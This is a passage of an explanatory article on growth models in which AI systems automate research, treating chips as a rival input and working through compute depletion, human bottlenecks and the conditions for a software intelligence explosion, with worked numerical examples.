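# Compute as a rival input in growth models of automated research

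## Rival inputs, shared ideas and automated research

Growth models describe mathematically how an economy's output and technology change over time. In many of them, people spend hours on research, which yields ideas that raise what everyone else can produce. Economists have adapted these models to a world in which AI systems do part of the research, including research on better AI systems. The adapted models describe that world by the number of human researchers, the stock of computer chips that run the AI systems, the amount of work the systems get out of each chip, and the share of research work that the systems can do.

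A trained AI model is a large file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but a copy has to run on chips to do research, and a chip that spends an hour on one problem cannot spend the same hour on another. Compute therefore limits the supply of automated researchers in the growth models, even if one copy can do a researcher's work and a company could make a billion copies.

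### Weights and chip-hours

Economists call this difference rivalry. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents others from using it at the same time, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made the distinction central to growth theory. His example of a nonrival input is the design for a new product, which any number of factories can follow. He treats the ability to add as rival because a person who has it can be in only one place and cannot solve many problems at once, and because teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, applies the distinction to computing. A million workers can use a spreadsheet program whose code was written once, but each of them needs a computer.

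Romer granted that pure nonrivalry is an idealisation, since every design is stored on something physical, such as paper or a disk. His argument requires only that copying a design costs very little compared with creating it, and model weights easily meet that condition.

An AI researcher's skill is therefore separable from its working time, unlike a human's. A chemist's skill and working hours are both rival because they belong to one person. An AI system's skill is stored in its weights, which a company can copy freely, but its working hours come from chips. Each additional copy needs no training of its own, but it needs as many chip-hours as the first to do the same work.

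Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software matched the brain's capabilities using the same amount of computation, they calculate, the world's stock of Nvidia graphics processors in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world today. The result depends heavily on the assumption about software. If the software needed ten times as much computation for the same work, the same processors could support only a tenth as many researchers.

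Two separate quantities are at work in that calculation. The compute stock, Z, is the physical computing capacity available to run AI systems that do research. Efficiency, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the research output that a unit of compute yields on tasks that AI can already do. Their product is effective compute:

X = νZ

X is measured in researcher-equivalents, so X = 1,000 means that the chips accomplish as much on those tasks as 1,000 people would.

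Z is rival and the ideas behind ν are not, so a firm that expands must add more Z but can reuse the ideas. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would have produced three times the original storage. In automated research, chips take the place of the factories and software takes the place of the design. A company that wants more research labour from unchanged software needs more chips. Once discovered, a method that halves the computation needed for each answer works on every chip the company already has.

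### Research as a set of tasks

Efficiency applies only to work that AI can do, and research includes work that it may not be able to do. The simplest growth models cannot represent this distinction because they treat all research effort as a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

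Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, following a model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built for the whole economy. The tasks might include reading earlier work, writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results, though the mathematics treats them as points on a continuous line from 0 to 1. Humans can perform all the tasks, while AI can perform those up to a point α, the automated share, which Tadepalli calls "capability". On an automated task, human and AI work add together, so an hour's worth of either contributes the same amount.

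Research needs all of its tasks, so doing more of one makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. Laundry works the same way. A household has to wash its clothes and dry them, and if the clothes line is already full, a second washing machine will not produce many more dry shirts. It may produce a few, because the household would have time for longer spin cycles, which leave clothes less wet.

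The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input makes up for another. Formally it is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative cost of those inputs changes by one percent. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements. In the task model, total research is a kind of average of the output r(i) on each task i, and σ determines how strongly that average leans towards the weakest tasks:

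R = ( ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose the tasks are split into two halves, each with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. If σ is 0.5, raising output tenfold on one half raises the total only to about 1.8. Even unlimited output on that half could not raise the total past 2, because output on the other half is still 1. If σ is 2, the same tenfold increase raises the total to about 4.3, and further increases raise it without limit. When σ is below 1, abundance in some tasks therefore cannot make up for scarcity in others beyond a certain point.

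The evidence on whether research tasks are complements is indirect. Calibrated models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. These values draw on estimates of how readily capital replaces labour in whole economies. Estimates of σ between compute and research labour in AI research itself range from 0 (no substitution) to above 1. Assuming complements is still sensible, because a laboratory that could write code a hundred times faster but took as long as ever to decide what to write would not make progress a hundred times faster.

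R denotes research capacity, the most research that human researchers, L, and effective compute, X, can produce under the best allocation of both across the tasks.

### How research turns into progress

A second equation connects research to technology. Economists call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. Technology has no natural unit, so each author has to choose one or work without one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the technology of AI by how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. By one simple version of that measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

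On the right-hand side, δ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated effort: two teams working at the same time may find the same thing. If λ is 1, twice the research gives twice the speed, and if λ is 0.5, twice the research gives only about 41 percent more speed. The last symbol, β, is idea difficulty. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows its role most clearly, because the left-hand side then becomes the proportional growth rate of technology:

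growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the same research capacity yields smaller percentage improvements as technology advances. With β = 1, for instance, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given R produces. Some papers write φ for 1 − β, so φ is between 0 and 1 whenever β is. In that range, past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not by enough to keep percentage growth from slowing when R is fixed.

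Charles Jones built a growth theory on this equation in 1995. To hold the growth rate of A constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the steady growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research capacity. A constant number of researchers keeps making discoveries, but growth fades towards zero, so steady growth requires an ever larger number of researchers. The theory is called semi-endogenous growth because progress comes from research inside the model ("endogenous"), while its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the theory takes from outside.

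Computer chips provide the best-known evidence. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew steadily over that period, at about 35 percent a year. Jones points out that if ideas had not become harder to find, 18 times the research effort should have brought 18 times the growth rate. He derives a β of about 0.2 for chip density, compared with about 3 for the technology of the US economy as a whole (taking λ as 1 for the economy). Even the smaller β has a large cumulative effect, because chip density doubled nearly twenty times between 1971 and 2010.

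Trammell and Korinek note that the measurements determine the ratio λ/β but not whether both numbers are large or both are close to zero, so the data also fit a different interpretation. If both were close to zero, a fixed population of researchers could sustain constant growth, and adding researchers would hardly speed it up, perhaps because experiments have to be run in sequence. Automated researchers would then matter much less, however many the chips could run. The models of automated AI research considered here mostly follow Jones, and their conclusions depend on that choice.

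On the semi-endogenous view, research labour is the scarce input, and until now its growth has depended on people. Jones thought it unlikely that better researchers could substitute for more researchers. Twenty years of schooling raise a person's productivity by a fixed amount, but steady growth requires an input that keeps rising. AI adds another source of research labour, effective compute, which can grow through more chips or better software even if the population does not grow.

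### The chips inside the loop

When the research is AI research, the equations form a loop. Research raises A. A higher A makes AI systems more efficient, which raises ν, and more capable, which raises the automated share α. Both changes affect how much research comes next. If the loop were strong enough to keep accelerating with the compute stock and the number of human researchers fixed, it would produce a software intelligence explosion. Rivalry enters the loop through Z, and its effect depends on three things about the chips.

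When the compute stock Z is fixed and AI learns to do a new research task, the chip-hours for that task must come from tasks AI was already doing, an effect called compute depletion here. Whether automation still helps on balance, and for how long, depends on the task model and the idea production function together.

Another question is whether the stock of compute grows, and whether growth removes the effect or only postpones it. Most models of AI research leave this growth out because they cover short periods. Tadepalli fixes Z on the grounds that compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on the timescales for which people worry about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also hold compute fixed in their baseline model, and only later let economic output pay for more of it. The assumption is reasonable over months but harder to defend over longer periods. Trammell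 and Korinek report that the computing capacity of Nvidia's processors has doubled about every ten months for the last six years. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, investment adds to the stock of compute, hardware research improves each new chip, and adjustment costs make it expensive to expand too fast.

Z counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, which engineers call inference compute. Companies also use the same chips to test research ideas, train new models and serve paying customers. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments, training and inference for research separately in their model with bottlenecks. Tadepalli leaves out experiments and training, and says the results therefore cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion.

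## Dividing a fixed stock of compute among more tasks

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed research staff can still change how much research it does by changing how it assigns them to tasks. Tadepalli works out the best allocation for any automated share α, effective compute X and number of researchers L, and derives a formula for research capacity, R, that is short enough to evaluate by hand. Raising α while holding X and L fixed isolates the effect of automation.

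### The best allocation

Compute is useless on tasks that AI cannot do, so the laboratory puts all of it on automated tasks. It should also spread the compute evenly over them. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the laboratory gives 30 units of effective compute to each task in one half of the automated range and 10 units to each task in the other half. At that σ, task outputs are combined into total research using the harmonic mean, which is 15 for 30 and 10. Giving every task 20 units uses the same total compute and raises the mean to 20.

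As long as tasks are complements, any uneven split leaves room for a gain of this kind. Tadepalli proves this with Jensen's inequality. Because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, research is highest when the integral of r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) is smallest, which for a given total input happens when all the r(i) are equal.

Each automated task therefore gets X/α units of compute. By the same reasoning each human-only task gets L/(1−α) researchers, provided that all the researchers stay on tasks that AI cannot do. ("Per task" means per unit of length along the line of tasks, so 10 units of compute on half of the line come to 20 per task.) Putting these amounts into the average gives

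R = [ α (X/α)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The share α enters the first term twice. Outside the inner brackets it counts the automated tasks, and inside them it divides the compute among those tasks. Combining the two powers of α, and doing the same for 1−α, gives the form in which Tadepalli states the result:

R = [ α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

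This formula assumes that no researcher works on an automated task. Nothing prevents them from doing so, since human and AI work simply add together there. But an extra hour of work raises total research most on the tasks that have the least input, so researchers should stay where they are as long as X/α is larger than L/(1−α). The two amounts are equal at the threshold

α* = X/(L + X)

When the automated share exceeds α*, automated tasks would have less input than human-only tasks if all researchers stayed on human-only tasks. Some researchers should therefore return to automated tasks. Moving αL − (1−α)X of them gives every task an input of L + X, so research capacity is R = L + X at every automated share from α* to 1.

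### A laboratory with ten units of compute

With σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to

R = 1 / ( α²/X + (1−α)²/L )

Let L be 1 and X be 10, so the chips can do ten times as much work as the human staff on tasks AI can do.

| Automated share α | Compute per automated task | Researchers per human-only task | Research capacity R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 3.64 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.62 |
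| 0.909 (α*) | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At α = 0, AI can't do any of the tasks, so compute adds nothing and research capacity depends only on the researchers. When AI can do half of the tasks, the automated half has 20 units of input per task and the human half has 2. Capacity is 3.64, much closer to 2 than to 20, because tasks are complements. At α = 0.8, the researchers cover only a fifth of the tasks, and the gap in input per task is much smaller. The gap disappears at α = 10/11, or about 0.909.

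Beyond that point, capacity stays at 11. If 95 percent of tasks were automated, 45 percent of the researchers would work on tasks that AI can also do, and every task would still have an input of 11. If AI could do every task, each would get 10 units of input from compute and 1 from people.

Once AI can do some tasks, the combined input of chips and people, L + X, is 11. Further automation doesn't add to this total, but it lets the laboratory spread it more evenly across tasks. Capacity is a type of average that cannot exceed the ordinary average input per task, which is L + X here because the line of tasks has length 1. The two averages are equal only when every task receives the same input, so capacity peaks at L + X, and further automation cannot raise it.

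The threshold and the final capacity of 11 don't depend on σ, but with a lower σ more of the gain comes late. If σ were 0.3, capacity would be about 2.7 when half of tasks are automated and 8.4 when four fifths are. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it would be about 4.3 and 9.9.

### Why automation helps up to the threshold

When AI takes over another task, the laboratory spreads its compute over more tasks, so each automated task gets slightly less. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which each get slightly more labor. Automation raises total research if the gain from concentrating people exceeds the loss from spreading compute.

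In the worked case the comparison is easy to make, because R rises whenever 1/R falls. As α increases, 1/R changes at the rate

2α/X − 2(1−α)/L

The first term is the harm from spreading compute more thinly, and the second is the benefit from concentrating the researchers. At α = 0.5 the harm is 0.1 and the benefit is 1. At α = 0.8 they are 0.16 and 0.4, and at α* they cancel. The benefit is larger exactly when X/α exceeds L/(1−α), meaning each automated task has more compute than each human-only task has people. The same condition holds for every σ below 1, although the sizes of the two effects vary with σ.

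Tadepalli describes automation as raising research capacity on the assumption that X is greater than L. The formula does not require this when the automated share of tasks is low. Suppose the laboratory has half as much effective compute as researchers, with X = 0.5 and L = 1. The threshold is then one third. At α = 0.2, capacity is about 1.39, compared with 1 without AI. Automation helps here, even though compute is the scarcer input overall, because the compute covers only a fifth of the tasks, at 2.5 units per task, while the researchers cover four fifths at 1.25 per task. When one third of tasks are automated, both figures are 1.5 and capacity peaks at 1.5.

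If a laboratory ignored the threshold and left every automatable task entirely to its half-unit of compute, its research capacity would fall back to 1.33 when half of tasks were automatable and to 0.76 when four fifths were. At 0.76, it would do less research than its people would do without AI. This never happens under the best allocation, because researchers return to tasks that have too little compute.

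The world's ratio of compute to researchers may be closer to this second laboratory's than to that of the laboratory with ten units of compute. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world's Nvidia processors could run about as many virtual researchers as there are human ones, so X would roughly equal L if the processors did nothing else. Research capacity would then stop rising once half of tasks were automated, at twice what the humans could do alone. The ratio could be very different in AI research, because a few companies with small research staffs hold a large share of the chips. A laboratory whose effective compute was 100 times its staff would keep gaining from automation until about 99 percent of tasks were automated.

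### Compute depletion

The formula separates the two effects more clearly if each power of α becomes a multiplier on the input it belongs to:

R = [ (α^(−1/(1−σ)) X)^((σ−1)/σ) + ((1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) L)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Compute's multiplier, α^(−1/(1−σ)), is very large when AI can do only a few tasks, and it falls towards 1 as α rises towards 1. Labour's multiplier, (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), starts at 1 and grows without limit as α rises. Multiplying either one by its input gives the research the laboratory could do with an unlimited amount of the other input.

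With ten units of compute and half of the tasks automated, the multiplier on compute is 4, so the laboratory would have a capacity of 40 if it had unlimited people. With four fifths of the tasks automated, the multiplier is about 1.56, and capacity with unlimited people would be only 15.6. The multiplier on labour rises from 4 to 25 over the same range. Compute depletion is the fall in compute's multiplier, which happens even though the stock of compute, X, stays at 10.

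The laboratory would need 16 units of compute instead of 10 to keep 20 units on every automated task as α rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Its capacity would then be 12.5, compared with 9.62 when it spreads its 10 units over more tasks.

Automating more tasks gives compute more uses but leaves less of it for each task. Which effect is larger depends on σ. If σ were 2, so that tasks were substitutes, compute's multiplier would equal α and rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The laboratory could then make up for low output on one task with high output on another. When σ is below 1, it can't do this well, so the reduction in compute per task outweighs the wider range of uses, causing depletion.

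Despite depletion, additional compute becomes more valuable as the automated share of tasks rises to α*. In the worked case, for small additions to the stock, each unit of compute raises research capacity by about 0.03 when half of the tasks are automated, by 0.59 when four fifths are, and by a full unit from α* on. At low automated shares, the laboratory has far more compute per task than it can use well, because human-only tasks hold research back. Automation eases that constraint, so extra chips add more to research capacity even as the multiplier on the whole stock falls.

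### The limit that people set

Labour's term in the formula has a separate use. If compute becomes unlimited, the threshold α* moves towards 1 and compute's term drops out, which leaves

R̄(α) = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

This is the human-bottleneck bound, the most research a laboratory could do at a given automated share, however many chips it had. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of such a bottleneck. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. More chips speed up the inversions, but the same number of people still have to make those decisions.

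Tadepalli proves that research capacity can never exceed the smaller of L + X and the human-bottleneck bound. Automating more tasks raises only the human bound, while adding compute raises only L + X. In the worked case, when half of tasks are automated, the human bound is 4 and L + X is 11. Capacity is already 3.64, and doubling the compute raises it only to 3.81. When four fifths of tasks are automated, the human bound is 25, and the same doubling raises capacity from 9.62 to about 13.9.

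The height of the human bound depends heavily on σ, although the position of the threshold is independent of σ. With one unit of researchers and 90 percent of tasks automated, the bound is about 27 if σ is 0.3, exactly 100 if σ is 0.5 and about 370 if σ is 0.61.

That range matters because economists disagree about σ for reasons beyond measurement error. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 as their baseline for the US economy. Statistical estimates of how easily capital replaces labour include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines when wages rise. In the task model, σ is defined with the set of automated tasks held fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as an upper limit on it. If they are right, Tadepalli's 0.61, which comes from *GATE* and rests on the same kind of estimate, is probably too high, and reliance on human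 labour slows research more than Tadepalli's central case implies. However, their argument concerns production in the whole economy and does not directly measure how easily one research task substitutes for another. Tadepalli also allows for values from 0 to 0.83.

### From capital to compute

Economists worked out these effects for machines in general before anyone applied them to AI researchers. Joseph Zeira built an early version of the task model in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) to study why only some countries adopt new technology. Producers in the model adopt a machine only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile, and adoption widens productivity differences between countries.

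Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present a simplified version of Zeira's model. One worker produces one unit of a non-automated task, and one unit of capital produces one unit of an automated task. Output is the product of the task outputs, each raised to a power, so σ = 1. Under this rule, the laboratory in the worked case would have a capacity of the square root of 20 × 2, or about 6.3, with half of its tasks automated. Automation would still raise the laboratory's capacity only while compute per automated task exceeded people per human-only task.

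Zeira's version differs mainly in having no human-bottleneck bound. With σ = 1, unlimited compute on half of the tasks would give unlimited research, however few people covered the other half. Zeira's version also has no separate depletion of compute, because in a product of this kind a multiplier on either input is equivalent to a multiplier on the whole.

Aghion and colleagues changed the model because of a different problem. Zeira's version predicts that growth rates and the share of income going to capital should both rise as automation spreads, whereas in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. They therefore set σ below 1 and divided capital evenly over the automated tasks and labour evenly over the rest. With α as the symbol for the automated share, their equation for output is

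Y = A [ α (K/α)^ρ + (1−α) (L/(1−α))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the economy's output, A its general level of technology and K its capital stock, while ρ is (σ−1)/σ. Setting A to 1 and replacing K with effective compute gives Tadepalli's formula below the threshold, with the same multipliers.

Aghion and colleagues conclude that automation is both "labor-augmenting" and "capital-depleting", terms that later writers borrow from them. A change is labour-augmenting if it has the same effect on output as adding workers, and capital-depleting if it has the same effect as reducing capital. Aghion and colleagues call the result surprising, since one might expect automation to augment capital, and they note that it reverses when σ is above 1. Tadepalli calls the same effect on compute "dilution".

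In Aghion and colleagues' model, automated tasks use only capital, so they have to assume that capital is plentiful enough for automation to raise output. This requires K/α to exceed L/(1−α), which is equivalent to α being below Tadepalli's threshold. Tadepalli drops the assumption of plentiful capital and lets people return to automated tasks, which produces the flat part of the research-capacity formula. Capital also accumulates in Aghion and colleagues' model, whereas Tadepalli's compute stock is fixed.

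Some evidence suggests that depletion occurs in real economies as well as in the model. Jones and Tonetti use US data to separate productivity growth into a part that acts like extra labour and a part that acts like extra capital. In the private business sector between 1950 and 2023, the labour part grew by 2.3 percent a year and the capital part shrank by 1.0 percent a year. Machines improved over those decades, but firms also spread their capital over more tasks, which may explain the negative figure. Jones and Tonetti's theory separates this effect, which they call "capital depletion", from the improvement of the machines themselves.

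Jones and Tonetti do not measure depletion directly. They calculate the labour part from labour productivity and labour's share of income, and the capital part as the residual needed to match total productivity growth. The capital part rose in some industries, by 2.6 percent a year in agriculture and by 9.5 percent a year in computer manufacturing. They suggest that general productivity growth, or machines that improved quickly while automation spread only modestly, could explain these increases. The national figure is therefore consistent with depletion but does not show how large it was.

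### When newly automated tasks need more compute

Tadepalli's formula assumes that every automated task needs the same compute for the same output. Tadepalli measures tasks by the hours that people need for them, so a task that takes a person ten hours can take ten times as much compute as a task that takes one hour. The assumption is only that AI needs the same compute per human hour replaced on every automated task.

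Compute may not be equally productive at every task. In the model, a system that does a task badly counts as one that needs a lot of compute to do it adequately, and AI often does a task badly when it first becomes able to do it. Other task models allow productivity to differ across tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a task model with fixed capital and labour, the productivity of capital depends on accumulated data and on a coefficient that stays level or falls from each task to the next. Each task goes to whichever input is more productive at it, so automation starts with the tasks that suit machines best and later extends to tasks that suit them less well.

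The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that σ is zero, so that tasks are strict complements and extra output on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. The laboratory then wants the same output on every automated task. AI can already do half of all tasks, using one unit of compute per unit of output, and it now learns to do another tenth of all tasks, using ten units of compute per unit of output. Producing one unit of output on every automated task used to require 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of compute. It now requires 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 units. The same chips therefore produce a third as much on each automated task as before, and spend two thirds of their time on the new tasks. If the new tasks had needed only one unit of compute per unit of output, output per automated task would have fallen by only a sixth.

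Whether that fall slows research depends on how much compute the laboratory had to spare. With ten units of compute and one unit of researchers, output per automated task drops from 20 to about 6.7. The researchers now cover 40 percent of tasks instead of 50, so their output per task rises from 2 to 2.5. Because the human tasks still limit research, capacity also rises from 2 to 2.5, even though the newly automated tasks need more compute. Further automation would help less. If every task beyond the first half needed ten times the compute, automation would stop raising capacity at 72.5 percent of tasks, with capacity at about 3.6. If all tasks needed the same compute, it would stop at 90.9 percent, with capacity at 11.

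The damage is smaller when tasks are less strictly complementary, because the laboratory can do less of the tasks that need the most compute. Jones and Tonetti's general version of the multiplier lets machine productivity vary by task. When it is applied to compute, a task that needs c times as much has the same effect on the multiplier as c^(1−σ) ordinary tasks. A task that needs ten times as much compute counts as ten ordinary tasks when σ is zero, about 3.2 when it is 0.5 and about 2.5 when it is 0.61. With σ = 0.5 and the same expansion from 50 to 60 percent of tasks, capacity rises from 3.64 to 4.41 if the new tasks need ten times as much compute as the old ones, and to 5.10 if they need no more.

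Differences in how much compute and labour tasks need could also work in the laboratory's favour. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess or complicated mathematics, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Automating a task on which people are slow frees more of their time than automating an average one. In research, AI might take over long calculations early and leave people with quick judgements, so each step of automation would free a lot of human time while using little compute. Which pattern is more common in AI research is an empirical question, and the answer could change as the remaining tasks become harder.

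Allowing productivity to differ by task also changes when the benefit of automation arrives. In Tadepalli's model, AI is useless at a task until α reaches it, and is then as efficient at it as at every other automated task. The laboratory therefore gains as soon as AI takes over the task, provided α is below the threshold. Jones and Tonetti consider machines that improve gradually. A firm then switches a task from people to machines when both cost the same, and the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines doing the task keep improving faster than people do.

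That later gain can be very large. Jones and Tonetti calculate that productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with machines and people improving as they actually did. If AI learns research tasks gradually, the automated share matters mainly because it determines how much of research benefits from the next improvement in efficiency.

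## Progress over time when compute is fixed

The loop from research to better AI and back can run on a fixed stock of chips. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in technology adds to the automated share and to efficiency. Tadepalli describes each of these links with a single exponent:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c A^η

Here c is a constant, and the number of researchers, L, and the compute stock, Z, stay fixed. A 1 percent rise in technology, A, shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ (mu) percent and raises the output of a unit of compute by η (eta) percent. When A is 1, AI can't do any of the tasks. If μ is 1, AI can do half of them when A reaches 2, 90 percent when it reaches 10 and 99 percent when it reaches 100.

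### Automation without efficiency gains

Suppose that η is zero, so AI learns new tasks but never gets more work out of a chip. Effective compute, X, is then constant, and research capacity cannot exceed L + X at any automated share. Putting that ceiling into the idea production function limits how fast technology can grow:

growth rate of A ≤ δ (L + X)^λ A^(−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, and A^(−β) shrinks as A rises. So the growth rate falls towards zero, no matter how quickly AI takes over tasks.

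The decline is easiest to see when λ and β are both 1. The idea production function then becomes dA/dt = δR, so constant research adds the same amount to A every year. As A grows, that amount becomes a smaller percentage of it. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate and takes twice as long as the one before.

The laboratory with ten units of effective compute and one unit of researchers shows the whole path of progress. The illustrative values are 0.5 for σ, 1 for μ, and 0.1 for δ, with δ chosen so that technology initially grows by 10 percent a year.

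| Technology A | Automated share α | Research capacity R | Growth of A per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.64 | 18.2% |
| 3.3 | 0.70 | 7.12 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9.62 | 19.2% |
| 11 | 0.909 | 11 | 10% |
| 22 | 0.955 | 11 | 5% |
| 44 | 0.977 | 11 | 2.5% |

The growth rate of A more than doubles before it starts to fall. The laboratory takes about 15 years to raise A from 1 to 11, compared with the 100 years its people would have needed without AI. The next three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years. From A = 11 on, the laboratory does eleven times as much research as its people would do alone, and its growth rate falls in the same way as theirs would.

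This path does not count as a software intelligence explosion, because the rise in growth is only temporary.

A temporary rise could still be very large if the laboratory has a lot of compute for each researcher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's. Leading developers employ thousands of human researchers. If X is 1,000 times L in the example above, growth peaks at about 16 times its starting rate, when AI can do 97 percent of tasks. Growth falls back to its starting rate only after A has risen a thousandfold.

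Idea difficulty determines how quickly growth fades after that. If β is about 0.2, as Jones derived for chip density, A would rise 32-fold with constant research before its growth rate halved. If β is 3, his figure for the US economy, each doubling of A would cut its growth rate to an eighth.

Growth fades in the long run because the supply of research labour has stopped rising, while each further percentage improvement in technology needs more of it. Compute depletion is not the cause. With σ at 0.5, compute's multiplier is already down to 1.02 when AI can do 99 percent of tasks, and it can't fall below 1, so spreading the chips over the last few tasks lowers it very little further.

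### Efficiency as population growth

Jones's theory already gives this result for a constant number of human researchers. Tadepalli points out that it also applies to automated researchers when chips and software efficiency are both fixed, because the number of automated researchers is then constant too. Automation lets them work in more occupations but does not increase their number.

Efficiency gains expand the automated research workforce even when compute is fixed. If a new method doubles ν, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Tadepalli therefore compares efficiency gains to population growth in a semi-endogenous model. The automated population could grow much faster than any human one. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI did all the research, today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas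 the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor.

Growth in the automated population can form a feedback loop because it comes from the research itself, unlike human population growth in Jones's theory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes an earlier model with a similar loop. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied human population over the last million years and found that its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. He modelled population and technology as each increasing the other, and the model produced growth that kept speeding up.

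With efficiency included, effective compute is X = cZA^η, and the limit on growth becomes

growth rate of A ≤ δ (L + cZA^η)^λ A^(−β)

When A is large, nearly all of the research labour comes from chips, and the right-hand side is now roughly proportional to A^(λη−β), so the limit rises with A only if λη is greater than β. If λ and β are again 1 and η is 0.5, each doubling of A increases the automated workforce by 41 percent but halves the percentage growth from a given amount of research, so the limit falls by 29 percent. If η is 1, the two effects cancel. If η is 1.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 2.8 and the limit rises by 41 percent.

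The elasticity of substitution, σ, affects how much compute's multiplier falls while AI is taking over tasks, but the multiplier ends at 1 whatever σ is, so σ does not appear in this race.

### Efficiency without enough automation

Efficiency gains cannot sustain acceleration either if too many tasks still need people. Suppose AI can do half of research and never learns the rest. The laboratory with ten units of effective compute is then already close to the limit set by its human researchers, so making its chips a hundred times as efficient would raise its research output by only about 10 percent.

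Economists call this pattern the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others that people still need, the slow ones take up a growing share of total cost and eventually determine the overall rate of growth. According to Tadepalli, this is why Aghion and colleagues treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

Tadepalli's own condition is about speed. AI never does every task in this model, because A^(−μ) is always above zero, but the human-only share keeps shrinking. Each time it halves, the human-bottleneck bound rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), which is 4 when σ is 0.5. Replacing 1 − α with A^(−μ) in the bound gives L × A^(μ/(1−σ)), so even with unlimited compute

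growth rate of A ≤ δ L^λ A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

Automation can approach 100 percent of research tasks and still be too slow to keep technology growing at its initial rate, when people did all the research. If λ = β = 1, σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the exponent on A is −0.2. When A reaches 1,000, AI can do about 94 percent of tasks, but technology can grow at no more than a quarter of its initial rate. At A = 1,000,000, AI can do 99.6 percent of tasks and the limit is about 6 percent of the initial rate. The share of tasks left to people is tiny, but it would have to be even smaller to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

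### The two-part condition

Research capacity therefore has two ceilings. The ceiling set by total labour, L + X, eventually grows in proportion to A^η, and the ceiling set by people grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Tadepalli proves that capacity eventually grows in proportion to the slower-growing ceiling. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λm−β), where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), and it rises with A only if λm > β.

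Dividing by β turns this into a condition on two numbers, the efficiency returns and the capability returns:

r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion happens in the model if and only if r_E and r_C are both greater than 1. If technology and research have been growing at steady rates, r_E is the number of times effective compute doubles, with the chips fixed, for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability returns, r_C, are the same measure for the human-bottleneck bound. When r_E is 1.5, a doubling of cumulative research yields 1.5 doublings of automated labour, which is more than the next doubling of research requires. When r_E is 0.8, it yields less automated labour than the next doubling of research requires.

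The smaller number governs the long run. With λ and β at 1 and σ at 0.5, some combinations work out as follows.

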